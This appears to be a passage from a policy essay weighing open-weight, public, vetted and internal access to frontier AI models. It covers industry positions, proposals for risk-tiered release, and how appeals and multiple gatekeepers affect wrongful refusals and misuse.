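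Both sides in this dispute have money at stake. Signatories such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft sell the chips and computing power that open models run on. Developers of closed models stand to gain from more scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. OpenAI has taken both sides, warning officials about powerful open-weight models and also signing the letter. These positions are compatible if OpenAI objects only to the most dangerous releases.

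Replying for Anthropic, Dario Amodei said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop terrorists, since they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He worries most that an authoritarian government will use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or repress its people. That danger doesn't depend on open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to an army.

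Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The chip controls would make a Chinese monopoly on the best AI less likely. They wouldn't restrain an American president or company seeking the same monopoly, and would make either one stronger relative to China.

The central disagreement is about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The letter expects it to favour defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, particularly in biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but defences would take years to build. Hugging Face's experience supports the letter's view on software. On pandemics, the evidence supports Amodei, because vaccines are slow to produce and air filters are slow to install. A single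 policy for all open-weight models would therefore be too strict for some abilities or too loose for others.

The letter and Amodei also differ on when to act. The letter calls for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting until people are harmed is risky when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. But tests can miss abilities that someone later brings out with further training, as Z.ai did when it made GLM-5.2 much better at hacking. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because it fears biological weapons too.

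Several proposals would make release depend on risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends several tiers of openness, with each model's tier based on a risk assessment. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests giving the leading American developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had approved each one. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues for more caution about any government role, because open models are a safeguard against officials who interfere with access to information. Under either of the first two proposals, the evaluators would control access to models, so it would matter a lot who appointed them.

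### Four kinds of access compared

| | Open weights | Public access | Vetted access | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can monitor private copies | Filters block many requests, and the company can close accounts | The company knows its users, but thieves can take over their accounts | Outsiders have to steal the model, but insiders can misuse it |
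| Checks on the developer | Strong for the published model, weak for anything unreleased | Outsiders can test the model until the company cuts them off | Good only if watchdogs are among the users | Almost none without inspectors |
| Usefulness to defenders | Works in an emergency and keeps data private, but is months behind and needs good hardware | Easy to get, but refuses some security work | The best tools, for those who get approval in time | Helps only the company and those it chooses to help |
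| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the copies | The company or a government can end access within hours | The company can remove one user at a time | The company can release the model later, but can't undo what it has already done with it |

A supplier that can withdraw a model from a criminal can also withdraw it from a critic. Under the order in June, hundreds of millions of customers lost access at once. The ability to withdraw access is therefore an advantage when the main danger is misuse, but a disadvantage when the main danger is the supplier or the government that gives it orders.

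How long access should be limited to vetted users depends on what they do with the time. For software, a few months can be enough to fix many flaws, and after that an open-weight model will probably have similar abilities. Keeping the public out any longer would give the chosen companies a lasting advantage and protect very little. In biology, defenders need years and far fewer people have a good reason to use the dangerous abilities, so a short list is easier to justify for longer. The restriction would still fail once somebody published an equally capable model.

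Prolonged internal use is hardest to justify on these tests, because the developer keeps all the benefits and faces almost no checks. It can still be the right choice for a model that nobody knows how to control, but the developer then has a strong reason to restrict its own use as well.

### Appeals, published criteria and several gatekeepers

A right of appeal would let someone other than the original decision-maker correct a mistake. Applicants would first need written reasons, since it is hard to contest an order like the one Anthropic received in June, which contained almost no explanation. Appeals would also have to be fast. If vetted users get access five months before everyone else, a court that takes six months to decide can't help a hospital that the company wrongly refused. An independent panel could rule within days, and courts could review its decisions later.

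Published criteria would let organisations prepare their applications before they were under attack. If the company also published the numbers and types of applicants it accepted, journalists could check whether it favoured its own customers or a government's allies. But people can game a public standard. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that AI companies might do this with the benchmarks in a regulation. A criminal could study a list of required documents and forge them. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing who is eligible while keeping their methods of detecting fraud secret.

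Having several gatekeepers would make each of them less powerful. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable, its customers could turn to OpenAI. But a criminal also gets several chances. Suppose each of *n* companies wrongly refuses an honest applicant with probability *r* and wrongly accepts a malicious one with probability *m*. If their mistakes are independent, all of them refuse the honest applicant with probability *r*^n, and at least one accepts the malicious applicant with probability

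1 − (1 − *m*)^n

| Number of gatekeepers | Honest applicant shut out everywhere (*r* = 20%) | Malicious applicant accepted somewhere (*m* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

With these numbers, adding a second gatekeeper prevents most wrongful exclusions, while adding three more mainly helps criminals. Real companies would make some of the same mistakes. If they all required a corporate email address and a security certificate, they would all refuse a volunteer who maintains an important program alone. And if one government could order all of them to refuse an applicant, that applicant would have no alternative. Companies could catch more criminals by sharing the names of applicants they reject, but then one company's mistake could shut an honest applicant out everywhere, and only an appeal would correct it.
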